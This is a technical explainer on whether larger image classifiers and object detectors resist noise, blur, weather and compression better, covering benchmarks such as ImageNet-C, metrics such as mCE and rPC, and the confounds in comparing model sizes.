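# Does a larger model resist image corruption better? The trend, the exceptions and the overfitting explanation in image classification and detection

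## How corruption robustness is measured, and what counts as making a model larger

Corruption robustness is how well a computer vision model keeps its accuracy when noise, blur, bad weather or file compression has altered the image. These changes come from ordinary causes, such as low light, a moving camera, frost on the lens or JPEG compression, rather than from an attacker. Models that score well on clean data, meaning the unaltered images of a standard training or test set, can lose much of their accuracy on corrupted images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) found that common object detectors kept only about 30 to 60% of their score on clean images.

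Developers often release a model as a size series, which is one design at several sizes, from a version small enough for a phone to one that needs a powerful graphics card. The larger versions usually do better on clean data and, in most experiments, on corrupted images too. In some size series, however, a larger model scores worse than a smaller one. This reversal may appear on one measure but not another, and the two models often differ in more than size.

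### Classification and detection

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. On ImageNet, the standard dataset for this task, it chooses among 1,000 classes. Its top-1 error is the share of test images for which its first choice is wrong.

An object detector has to find every object in a scene, draw a box around it and name its class. A box counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps sufficiently with the one a human annotator drew. Overlap is measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Average precision summarises what share of the detector's boxes are correct as it finds more of the objects, and mean average precision (mAP) averages this over all classes. On COCO, a widely used set of everyday scenes, the score is also averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so loosely placed boxes lower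 the score.

Most detectors have a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns those features into boxes and labels. Developers usually train the backbone first as a classifier on a large general dataset, a step called pre-training, and then train the whole detector on its own task.

### ImageNet-C and COCO-C

Most research on the subject builds on one test set, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by using programs to simulate damage to the ImageNet validation images. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups.

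| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. The mildest are hardly noticeable, and the strongest nearly destroy the picture. Where possible, the programs that apply the corruptions vary them from image to image, so no two images have the same fog. The labels stay the same because the object is still in the picture.

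The test corruptions are meant to be new to the model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 types. They supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for checking a method during development. They allow ordinary augmentation, which means making random changes to training images, such as cropping and mirroring, to add variety.

Training sets gathered from the web have weakened this condition because they already contain blurred and compressed pictures, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*. Recent models' scores on the older benchmarks are saturating, but it is unclear whether these models can handle unfamiliar corruptions or were simply trained on similar ones. This uncertainty affects comparisons of model size whenever the larger model also had the larger training set.

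For detection, Michaelis and colleagues created COCO-C by adapting the same 15 corruptions to images of any size and applying them, again at five severities, to the COCO 2017 validation set. They made similar sets from PASCAL VOC, whose photographs are simpler, and from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

Corruption benchmarks measure a model's average performance under image changes chosen without regard to the model. They don't measure its worst-case performance, which is tested with attacks designed for that specific model.

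### The measures for classifiers

Let $E_{s,c}$ be a classifier's top-1 error on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an early deep network that serves as the reference. This gives the corruption error (CE) for one type, and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15:

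$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so that AlexNet itself scores 100. Lower is better.

The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet's error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many studies use as a baseline, has corruption errors of 80 and 57 on these two types, which correspond to actual error rates of about 71% and 32%. The division also gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well. One extra percentage point of error on brightness raises a model's mCE about 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%. A plain average of the error rates weights both points equally, so it can rank two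 models differently. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both mCE and the plain average. It also warns that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, so small differences between mCE values from separate papers deserve little weight.

A low mCE may simply reflect a model that is good at everything. To measure the loss itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on clean images, $E_{\mathrm{clean}}$, before dividing:

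$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of this quantity over the 15 types, and again lower is better.

ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise shows how corruption error and relative corruption error differ. Its error rises 47 points, from 23.9% on clean images to about 71%, while AlexNet's rises 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes on noisy images, yet its relative corruption error, which compares its increase with AlexNet's, is 104, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, because it started with higher accuracy and lost slightly more. The two measures can also give opposite results when a model gets larger. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) from 84.7 to 76.7 but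 raises the relative mCE from 103.9 to 105.0. From figures like these, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy in general explained most of the improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. A related measure, effective robustness, is accuracy on altered images beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts.

### The measures for detectors

Detection research starts from a score, where higher is better, and uses no reference model. If $P_{s,c}$ is the detector's mAP on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the plain average over all 75 combinations. The relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides it by the clean score:

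$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{s,c},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}},\qquad \text{relative drop}=1-\mathrm{rPC}$$

Some papers, including *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022), report the relative drop instead of rPC. The drop contains the same information with the direction reversed, so a smaller value is better.

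Two invented detectors show why the choice matters.

| | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP (mPC) | rPC | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40 | 24 | 60% | 40% |
| Detector B | 50 | 29 | 58% | 42% |

Which detector is more robust depends on the measure. Detector B scores five points higher on corrupted images, but it loses a larger share of its clean-image score. If B were the larger model in a size series, the result would count as a reversal by relative drop but not by mPC. Someone choosing a detector for a foggy road would take B, while someone asking whether the larger design itself resists fog better might prefer to compare the share lost.

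A detector's rPC can rise even when the detector gets worse on both clean and corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on COCO images repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Its clean score fell from 36.3 to 21.5 and its mPC from 18.2 to 14.1, but its rPC rose from 50.2% to 65.6% because the clean score fell by a larger proportion. The benchmark ranks models by mPC, and submissions are asked to include all three numbers.

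There is a less obvious trap in the ratio. Suppose that corruption takes the same number of points, $d$, from every detector. Then

$$\mathrm{rPC}=1-\frac{d}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

and rPC rises with the clean score although nobody has reduced the loss. With $d=16$, a detector at 40 has an rPC of 60% and one at 50 has 68%. Relative mCE, which compares differences, would register no such improvement. A better rPC for a larger model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the loss in points has also shrunk.

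### What grows in a size series

A network can grow in depth (more layers) or in width (more channels, the separate feature values that a layer computes at each position). Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it, because an ordinary convolutional layer's parameter count grows with the product of its input and output channels. Designers may also raise the input resolution, which adds computation but no parameters in a convolutional network.

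*EfficientNet* (2019) introduced a rule for increasing a network's depth, width and input resolution together. A single coefficient $\phi$ sets the model's size, and the three dimensions grow as $\alpha^{\phi}$, $\beta^{\phi}$ and $\gamma^{\phi}$ respectively, with constants that determine how the extra computation is divided among them. In the paper's experiments, widening alone soon stopped improving clean accuracy, but it worked much better in a deeper network with higher-resolution input. The rule makes sense for accuracy, but it complicates a study of robustness because the larger model also receives a more detailed image.

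A "fixed architecture" here means the same kinds of layers in the same arrangement, with only their number and dimensions changed. Real series of model sizes come close to this but don't fully match it. YOLO12, a recent member of the YOLO family of fast detectors, is a useful example because *YOLOv12* (Tian, Ye and Doermann, 2025) lists the settings for every size, from nano (n) to extra-large (x).

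| YOLO12 version | Parameters (millions) | Clean mAP on COCO | Scale augmentation | Mixup | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2.6 | 40.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| s | 9.3 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| m | 20.2 | 52.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| l | 26.4 | 53.7 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| x | 59.1 | 55.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

All five versions of YOLO12 take 640×640-pixel input and train for 600 epochs, or passes through the training set, but augmentation differs between versions. Scale augmentation resizes the training images, mixup blends two of them, and copy-paste inserts objects from one into another. All three are stronger for the extra-large version (YOLO12 x) than for the nano version (YOLO12 n), which uses no mixup. The large and extra-large versions would not train stably without residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a block's input directly to its output. In the nano version,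 these connections slightly lowered the score. The feed-forward layers inside the attention blocks also have different proportions in the two largest versions. If YOLO12 x were more or less robust than YOLO12 n, the number of parameters would therefore be only one possible cause.

Pre-training data can also change along with model size. Yamada and Otani tested detectors with backbones from the Swin Transformer series. Tiny has 29 million parameters, Small 50 million and Base 88 million. Tiny and Small were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class set, with images 224 pixels wide. One version of Base used the same data and resolution, a second used the much larger ImageNet-22k, and a third used ImageNet-22k with 384-pixel input. Comparing Small with the third version would change the data and resolution as well as the size. The three Base models have the same number of parameters,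 so parameter count cannot explain any difference in their scores.

Two results for ResNet-50 give a rough idea of how much training can matter when model size stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for a version with 76.1% clean accuracy. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists a version with 80.09% clean accuracy and an mCE of 67.98. Differences in the test pipeline may account for part of this, but the four-point gap in clean accuracy suggests that the second network had a better training recipe. The mCE gap is nearly nine points, somewhat more than the eight that separate ResNet-18 from ResNet-50 in the original benchmark. An apparent size effect of a few points between models that different teams trained in different years could therefore easily come from the training.

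Holding every setting constant does not fully solve the problem either because, for example, an augmentation strength that helps a large model may be too much for a small one. This is presumably why developers vary it. Few published comparisons change only model size.

### Two senses of "overfitting to clean images"

When a larger model does worse on corrupted images, a common explanation is that it has overfitted to clean data, but this could mean either of two things.

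Overfitting in the ordinary sense means that a model fits the incidental details of its training images so closely that its accuracy on new images of the same kind falls. The sign is a training score that keeps improving while the score on unseen clean images declines. Tian and colleagues report a possible hint of this in YOLO12. The nano version scored 39.5 on the clean validation images after 300 epochs, 40.6 after 600 and 40.4 after 800, and the small version scored 47.0, 48.0 and 47.7. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but declines of 0.2 and 0.3 points could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

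A model specialized to clean images relies on features that work on any clean image, seen or unseen, but fail once the image is corrupted. Fine texture is the standard example. An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while its high frequencies carry edges and small details. Noise and blur mainly disturb the high frequencies, and fog and reduced contrast act more on the low ones. *AugMix* (2019) tested classifiers by adding one frequency pattern at a time to small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. An ordinarily trained network tolerated low-frequency patterns well, but its error exceeded 80% for some high-frequency ones.

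Fine, high-frequency detail helps a model classify clean images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that augmentation that makes a model depend less on high frequencies considerably improves its resistance to noise but also considerably reduces its clean accuracy. This loss suggests that the network had not merely memorised the fine detail of its training images, since giving up memorised detail should not hurt accuracy on new ones. In the experiments of *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), training with Gaussian noise improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions but worsened it for low-frequency ones. A model can therefore rely on detail that noise destroys and still be fairly robust to fog, which is a low-frequency corruption.

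The two claims make different predictions about a larger model that does worse than a smaller one on corrupted images.

| Explanation | Score on training images | Score on unseen clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | higher | lower |
| Specialization to clean images | no particular prediction | the same or higher |

Unlike specialization, overfitting predicts a worse score on unseen clean images. If the larger model scores better on the clean test set but worse on the corrupted one, overfitting in the ordinary sense does not explain the result. Specialization might, but a difference in training could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues left the familiar techniques against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, out of their survey because these had not yet been shown to improve corruption robustness. This does not prove that the techniques fail, but it gives little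 reason to assume that reducing overfitting would also make a model more robust to noise.

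## ImageNet classifiers: the trend from ResNet-50 to much larger networks

The evidence that larger classifiers resist corruption better comes mainly from a few series of increasingly large networks that researchers tested on ImageNet-C between 2019 and 2022. In these series, the mean corruption error (mCE) fell with every increase in size, from ordinary ResNets to a network with more than 800 million parameters. The gain varied widely between designs and was usually smaller for networks that were already large.

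### The first comparisons, 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a smaller and a larger version of each of four network designs. VGG is a plain stack of layers, and ResNet adds residual connections. DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, and ResNeXt splits its layers into parallel groups of channels.

| Smaller and larger version | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
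|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 → VGG-19 | 31.0 → 27.6 | 93.5 → 88.9 | 123.3 → 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | 30.2 → 23.9 | 84.7 → 76.7 | 103.9 → 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | 25.6 → 22.9 | 73.4 → 66.4 | 92.8 → 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 → ResNeXt-101 | 22.9 → 21.0 | 68.2 → 62.2 | 88.6 → 80.1 |

The larger version had the lower mCE in all four pairs, by 4.6 to 8.0 points. AlexNet's error averages about 79% over the 15 corruption types, so one point of mCE corresponds to roughly 0.8 percentage points of actual error. Going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 therefore avoided about five mistakes per hundred corrupted images.

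Relative mCE measures the accuracy lost to corruption. It was nearly the same for larger and smaller versions of the older designs, VGG and ResNet, but more than eight points lower for the larger versions of the newer ones, DenseNet and ResNeXt. These larger DenseNet and ResNeXt networks were more accurate on clean images and also lost less accuracy when the images were corrupted. From these scores, Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that extra capacity and redundancy make large networks more stable on corrupted images, but they ran no experiment to test this.

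Network design also affected corruption robustness, apart from size. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes on clean images than ResNet-50, yet its mCE is 3.3 points lower. SqueezeNet, a very compact network, has a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet (41.8% against 43.5%) but a higher mCE, at 104.4.

### Wider networks trained on Instagram images

In 2019 Facebook AI released four versions of ResNeXt-101, trained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. All four have the same depth and 32 groups of channels. They differ only in the width of each group, which ranges from 8 to 48 channels, and the widest network has about 829 million parameters. In *Robustness properties of Facebook’s ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) tested all four on ImageNet-C, along with a network of the narrowest design trained only on ImageNet.

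| Channels per group | Training images | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ImageNet | 20.7 | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 17.8 | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 15.8 | 48.8 | 65.0 |
| 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 14.9 | 47.0 | 63.8 |
| 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 14.6 | 45.7 | 61.8 |

Comparing the four Instagram networks is one of the better-controlled tests of size because they share their training data, including any blurred or compressed pictures. A wide network may still learn more from those pictures than a narrow one.

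Each step in width lowered the mCE, by 2.9, 1.8 and 1.3 points, for a total of 6.0 points from 8 to 48 channels. Training the narrowest network on the Instagram images as well, with no change in its size, lowered the mCE by 14.9 points.

Orhan also tested whether the networks relied on texture, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The narrowest Instagram network went by shape in 39.1% of its decisions and the three wider ones in 42.7%, 40.6% and 42.8%, compared with about 96% for humans. Robustness to corruption improved along the series, but reliance on texture did not fall steadily. This complicates the idea that reliance on texture alone determines how well a network handles corrupted images.

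### From ResNet-50 to ResNet-500, 2021

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues compared larger models with three other proposed ways to improve robustness: self-attention, varied data augmentation and pre-training. To see whether robustness kept improving with size, they also trained three ResNets in a separate codebase, the deepest with 500 layers.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean error (%) | mCE, main results | mCE, separate codebase |
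|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-500 | – | – | – | 68.5 |

The improvement continued to 500 layers but slowed a little. The mCE fell by 4.1 points per doubling of depth between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and by 3.2 points per doubling between ResNet-152 and ResNet-500.

ResNet-152 did better than ResNet-50 on all 15 types of corruption. Its corruption error was 12 points lower for motion blur and JPEG compression, but only four points lower for fog and reduced contrast. The error also fell on a set of photographs with real blur, from 58.7% to 54.3%, compared with a fall from 65% to 58% on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs.

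ResNet-50 scored 3.9 points worse in the separate codebase, a difference of more than half the gain from moving to ResNet-152. That gain was still about seven points in both codebases.

Comparing a smaller and a larger ResNeXt from different studies can give a misleading estimate of the benefit of size. The ResNeXt-101 in the 2019 benchmark had 64 groups of 4 channels and an mCE of 62.2. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 had 32 groups of 8, which gives the same total width, and an mCE of 66.7, although its clean error was slightly lower. Compared with the ResNeXt-50 from 2019, the 2021 network improves mCE by 1.5 points, while the 2019 ResNeXt-101 improves it by 6.0.

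Augmentation reduced corruption error far more than extra depth did. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by running them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. Its mCE was 53.6, about 15 points lower than that of ResNet-500. Most of the benefit of a larger model remained after augmentation, however. ResNeXt-101's mCE was 10.0 points lower than ResNet-50's with ordinary training and 9.1 points lower, at 44.5, when both used the two augmentation methods. Part of ResNeXt-101's advantage comes from its design rather than its size.

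### Swin and ConvNeXt, 2022

By 2022 transformers had overtaken the older convolutional networks on ImageNet. The Swin Transformer compares parts of an image with one another inside small windows. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed a ResNet step by step until it resembled Swin, producing a purely convolutional network called ConvNeXt. They compared both designs with RVT, a transformer designed for robustness, on ImageNet-C.

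| Network | Training data and image width | Parameters (millions) | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 28.3 | 18.8 | 62.0 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 87.8 | 16.6 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 28.6 | 17.9 | 53.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 88.6 | 16.2 | 46.8 |
| RVT-S | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 23.3 | 18.1 | 49.4 |
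| RVT-B | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 91.8 | 17.4 | 46.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k, 384 pixels | 88.6 | 13.2 | 43.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-22k, 384 pixels | 197.8 | 12.5 | 40.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | ImageNet-22k, 384 pixels | 350.2 | 12.2 | 38.8 |

Within each series, the larger network again had the lower mCE, but this did not always hold across series. ConvNeXt-T did slightly better than Swin-B with a third of the parameters, and RVT-S did better than both with even fewer. ResNet-50 is almost as large as ConvNeXt-T, but its mCE of 76.7 is more than 23 points higher.

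ConvNeXt models have nearly the same architecture at every size. They differ only in their number of channels and blocks, and from B to XL only the channels increase. Liu and colleagues also used nearly the same training recipe for all sizes. The main difference was the rate of stochastic depth, a form of regularization that randomly skips blocks during training to reduce overfitting. On ImageNet-1k, the rate was 0.1 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.5 for ConvNeXt-B, so the 6.4-point gain from T to B reflects both a larger network and stronger regularization.

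Gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues trained their ResNet-50-sized networks with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of clean accuracy was at most 0.18 percentage points. The mCE values have no such estimate, but random variation would have to be many times larger on corrupted images to produce a difference of six or seven points.

The two largest ConvNeXts in the table were also pre-trained on about 14 million images, compared with 1.2 million in ImageNet-1k. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-1k alone, but overfitting left its final weights significantly less accurate than a running average of the weights during training. Their corruption results do not include that network. The results therefore show that a ConvNeXt with 200 or 350 million parameters is more robust when it has plenty of data, but not whether this holds for one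 that size trained only on the smaller dataset.

### The gain per doubling

These series span different ranges of size, so their raw gains are hard to compare. A common unit is the fall in mCE each time the number of parameters doubles. For a smaller network with $N_1$ parameters and a larger one with $N_2$, this is

$$g=\frac{\mathrm{mCE}_1-\mathrm{mCE}_2}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}$$

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the number of parameters increases by a factor of 2.35, or 1.23 doublings. The mCE falls by 7.4 points, or 6.0 points per doubling. The last column below expresses the gain as a share of the remaining mCE, since a network with an mCE of 40 has less room to improve than one with an mCE of 80.

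| Series | Parameters (millions) | Fall in mCE | Points per doubling | Share of mCE removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → 152, main results | 25.5 → 60 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.9% |
| ResNet-50 → 152, separate codebase | 25.5 → 60 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.7% |
| Swin-T → B | 28.3 → 87.8 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 7.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T → B | 28.6 → 88.6 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 7.6% |
| RVT-S → B | 23.3 → 91.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.7% |
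| ConvNeXt-B → L, ImageNet-22k | 88.6 → 197.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 5.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L → XL, ImageNet-22k | 197.8 → 350.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, 8 → 48 channels, Instagram | 88 → 829 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.7% |

Between about 25 and 90 million parameters, doubling the parameter count reduced mCE by a relative 7 to 8% in ResNet, Swin and ConvNeXt, even though their starting mCE ranged from 53 to 81. Above 90 million, each doubling reduced it by about 4 to 6%. RVT is an exception, improving only slightly at sizes where the other designs improved a lot.

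The table is only weak evidence that the benefit of size fades as networks grow, because every network in it with more than 100 million parameters also had a much larger training set. The extra data may already have supplied some of the robustness that size would otherwise have added. The slowdown within the ConvNeXt and Instagram series is better evidence, since the training data stay the same within each series, but clean accuracy was levelling off in both too. Whether robustness improved more than clean accuracy is a separate question.

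A doubling of parameters is also an imperfect unit because designers can add parameters in different ways. ResNet-152 gets its extra parameters from depth and the Instagram networks get theirs from width, while ConvNeXt-B is both deeper and wider than ConvNeXt-T. None of these comparisons varies depth and width separately within one design.

### A line through 36 models, 2025

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fitted one curve to 36 already trained models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. The models ranged from a YOLO classifier with 20 million parameters to PaliGemma, a model for images and text with 2.9 billion. For each model, they measured a failure rate, the share of images classified correctly when clean that the model got wrong after they were altered. They averaged this rate over six kinds of alteration: ImageNet-C, random colour changes, two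 sets of geometric patterns laid over the picture, objects moved onto artificial backgrounds, and artistic renditions such as paintings and sketches.

With $N$ as the number of parameters, the fitted failure rate in percent is

$$F=-13.39\,\log_{10}N+141.18$$

A tenfold increase in size is therefore associated with a failure rate 13.4 percentage points lower, and a doubling with a rate 4.0 points lower. The similarity to ConvNeXt's gain per doubling means little, because the failure rate is not divided by AlexNet's error and five of its six parts are unrelated to ImageNet-C.

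The line describes the models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, but it cannot hold far beyond that size range, because it reaches a failure rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative above that.

Individual models can also lie far from the line. The line predicts a failure rate of 19.9% for DINOv2-G, a network with 1.14 billion parameters trained on unlabelled images, but the measured rate was 10.3%. For a 198-million-parameter version of Swin V2, the successor to Swin, it predicts 30.1%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. The second error is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold change in size.

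### Why such a fit cannot isolate size

The 36 models differ in architecture, training method, data and image resolution as well as in size. Suppose that the failure rate really depends on the number of parameters and on some other quality $Q$, such as how good the training data are:

$$F=a+b\,\log_{10}N+c\,Q$$

A fit that leaves out $Q$ does not recover the true effect of size, $b$. Apart from random error, its slope will be

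$$\hat b=b+c\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average increase in $Q$ that accompanies a tenfold increase in $N$ among the models in the sample. If laboratories give their largest models the best data, $\delta$ is positive. Better data lower the failure rate, so $c$ is negative, and the fit makes size look more helpful than it is. Adding more models of the same kind does not correct this.

Zimmerli and colleagues recognised part of the problem. In their sample the correlation between model size and the number of training images was 0.59, so they fitted a second equation with both:

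$$F=-0.46\,\log_{10}N_{\text{images}}-12.53\,\log_{10}N+137.67$$

To separate the two, they converted them into uncorrelated combinations, fitted a linear function to these and translated the result back to the original quantities. If the procedure keeps both combinations, it gives the same coefficients as an ordinary regression on those quantities. It adjusts only for the number of training images.

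The number of training images is a poor measure of what a model learns from them. Four of the models are versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. All four have the ViT-L-14 architecture and 428 million parameters, but they were trained on different collections of web images. Their overall failure rates ranged from 18.5% to 27.1%, a spread equal to the predicted effect of more than two doublings. On ImageNet-C alone, averaged over the five severities, the best failed on 15.4% of images and the worst on 28.9%. Two BEiTv2 networks with 86 million parameters each differed only in whether their fine-tuning had included a larger ImageNet set. The one with the larger set failed on 16.8% of ImageNet-C images and the other on 19.6%.

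Architecture can even reverse the apparent effect of size. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet set. RepLKNet-31B, a convolutional network whose filters cover areas of up to 31×31 positions, had an mCE of 36.5. The transformer ViT-L/16 has many more parameters but had a worse mCE of 45.5. The two networks differ in design as well as size, so the gap can't be attributed to parameter count alone.

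## DeiT III: whether size helps beyond higher clean accuracy

Larger classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on clean images, so they should also make fewer on corrupted ones, even if size does nothing for robustness itself. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in DeiT III, a series of vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k. They attributed the larger models' better performance to higher clean accuracy rather than parameter count. They based this conclusion on one negative coefficient, and the accuracies published with that coefficient don't clearly support the conclusion.

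### Images with gradually stronger weather and style changes

CNS-Bench consists of pictures from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Dünkel and colleagues first tuned the text inputs so that the generated pictures of each class looked more like those in ImageNet. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the generator's weights, for every combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, such as heavy snow or cartoon style. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$ for the learned change, the generator runs with

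$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the shift. The benchmark uses $s=0$, which leaves the picture unshifted, and five strengths from 0.5 to 2.5. The adapter acts only during the last 75% of the generation steps, when the layout has largely formed, so the object stays in roughly the same place while the snow around it gets heavier.

Six of the shifts are weather effects (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are styles such as painting, graffiti and tattoo. None is noise, blur or compression, so the benchmark covers only part of corruption robustness.

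A strong shift can distort the object until it no longer belongs to its class. An automatic filter removed such pictures, leaving 192,168 of the original 420,000. Human reviewers checked a sample of 300 from the final set and found three that showed the wrong class. Weaker shifts often change little, and reviewers could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of pictures at strength 1, compared with 84% at strength 2.5.

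### The five sizes of DeiT III

| Size | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy, unshifted generated images (%) | Accuracy at strength 2.5 (%) | Drop (points) | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 | 81.3 | 92 | 77 | 15 | 0.747 |
| Medium | 39 | 82.9 | 92 | 78 | 14 | 0.758 |
| Base | 87 | 83.7 | 91 | 79 | 12 | 0.610 |
| Large | 304 | 84.6 | 91 | 80 | 12 | 0.574 |
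| Huge | 632 | 85.1 | 92 | 81 | 11 | 0.582 |

At the strongest setting, accuracy rises by about a point with each step up in size, and the drop shrinks from 15 points to 11. These figures are averages over the 14 shifts, each rounded separately. The relative corruption error covers all five strengths and compares each model's drop with AlexNet's. It also improves with size, except that Medium is slightly worse than Small and Huge is slightly worse than Large.

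The models differ in patch size as well as number of parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches before processing it. Huge uses patches 14 pixels wide, while the others use 16, so it processes 256 patches per image instead of 196.

### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs. Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, but among the 78 with ordinary training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. Changing the architecture improved accuracy on the new photographs little more than the change in clean accuracy predicted.

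Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern on several other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. The relationship is straightest after both accuracies have gone through the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\mathrm{shifted}})=a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

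Here $A_{\mathrm{shifted}}$ is accuracy on images that differ systematically from the clean ones, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the kind of shift. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularization or training time, the models moved along the same line. They showed this for a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set and for CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog.

The line fits some corruptions better than others. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy under fog and 94% under changed brightness, but only 44% under Gaussian noise. Two models with the same clean accuracy could therefore differ considerably on noisy images. Many corruptions followed the line more closely on ImageNet-C, but it remains unclear why.

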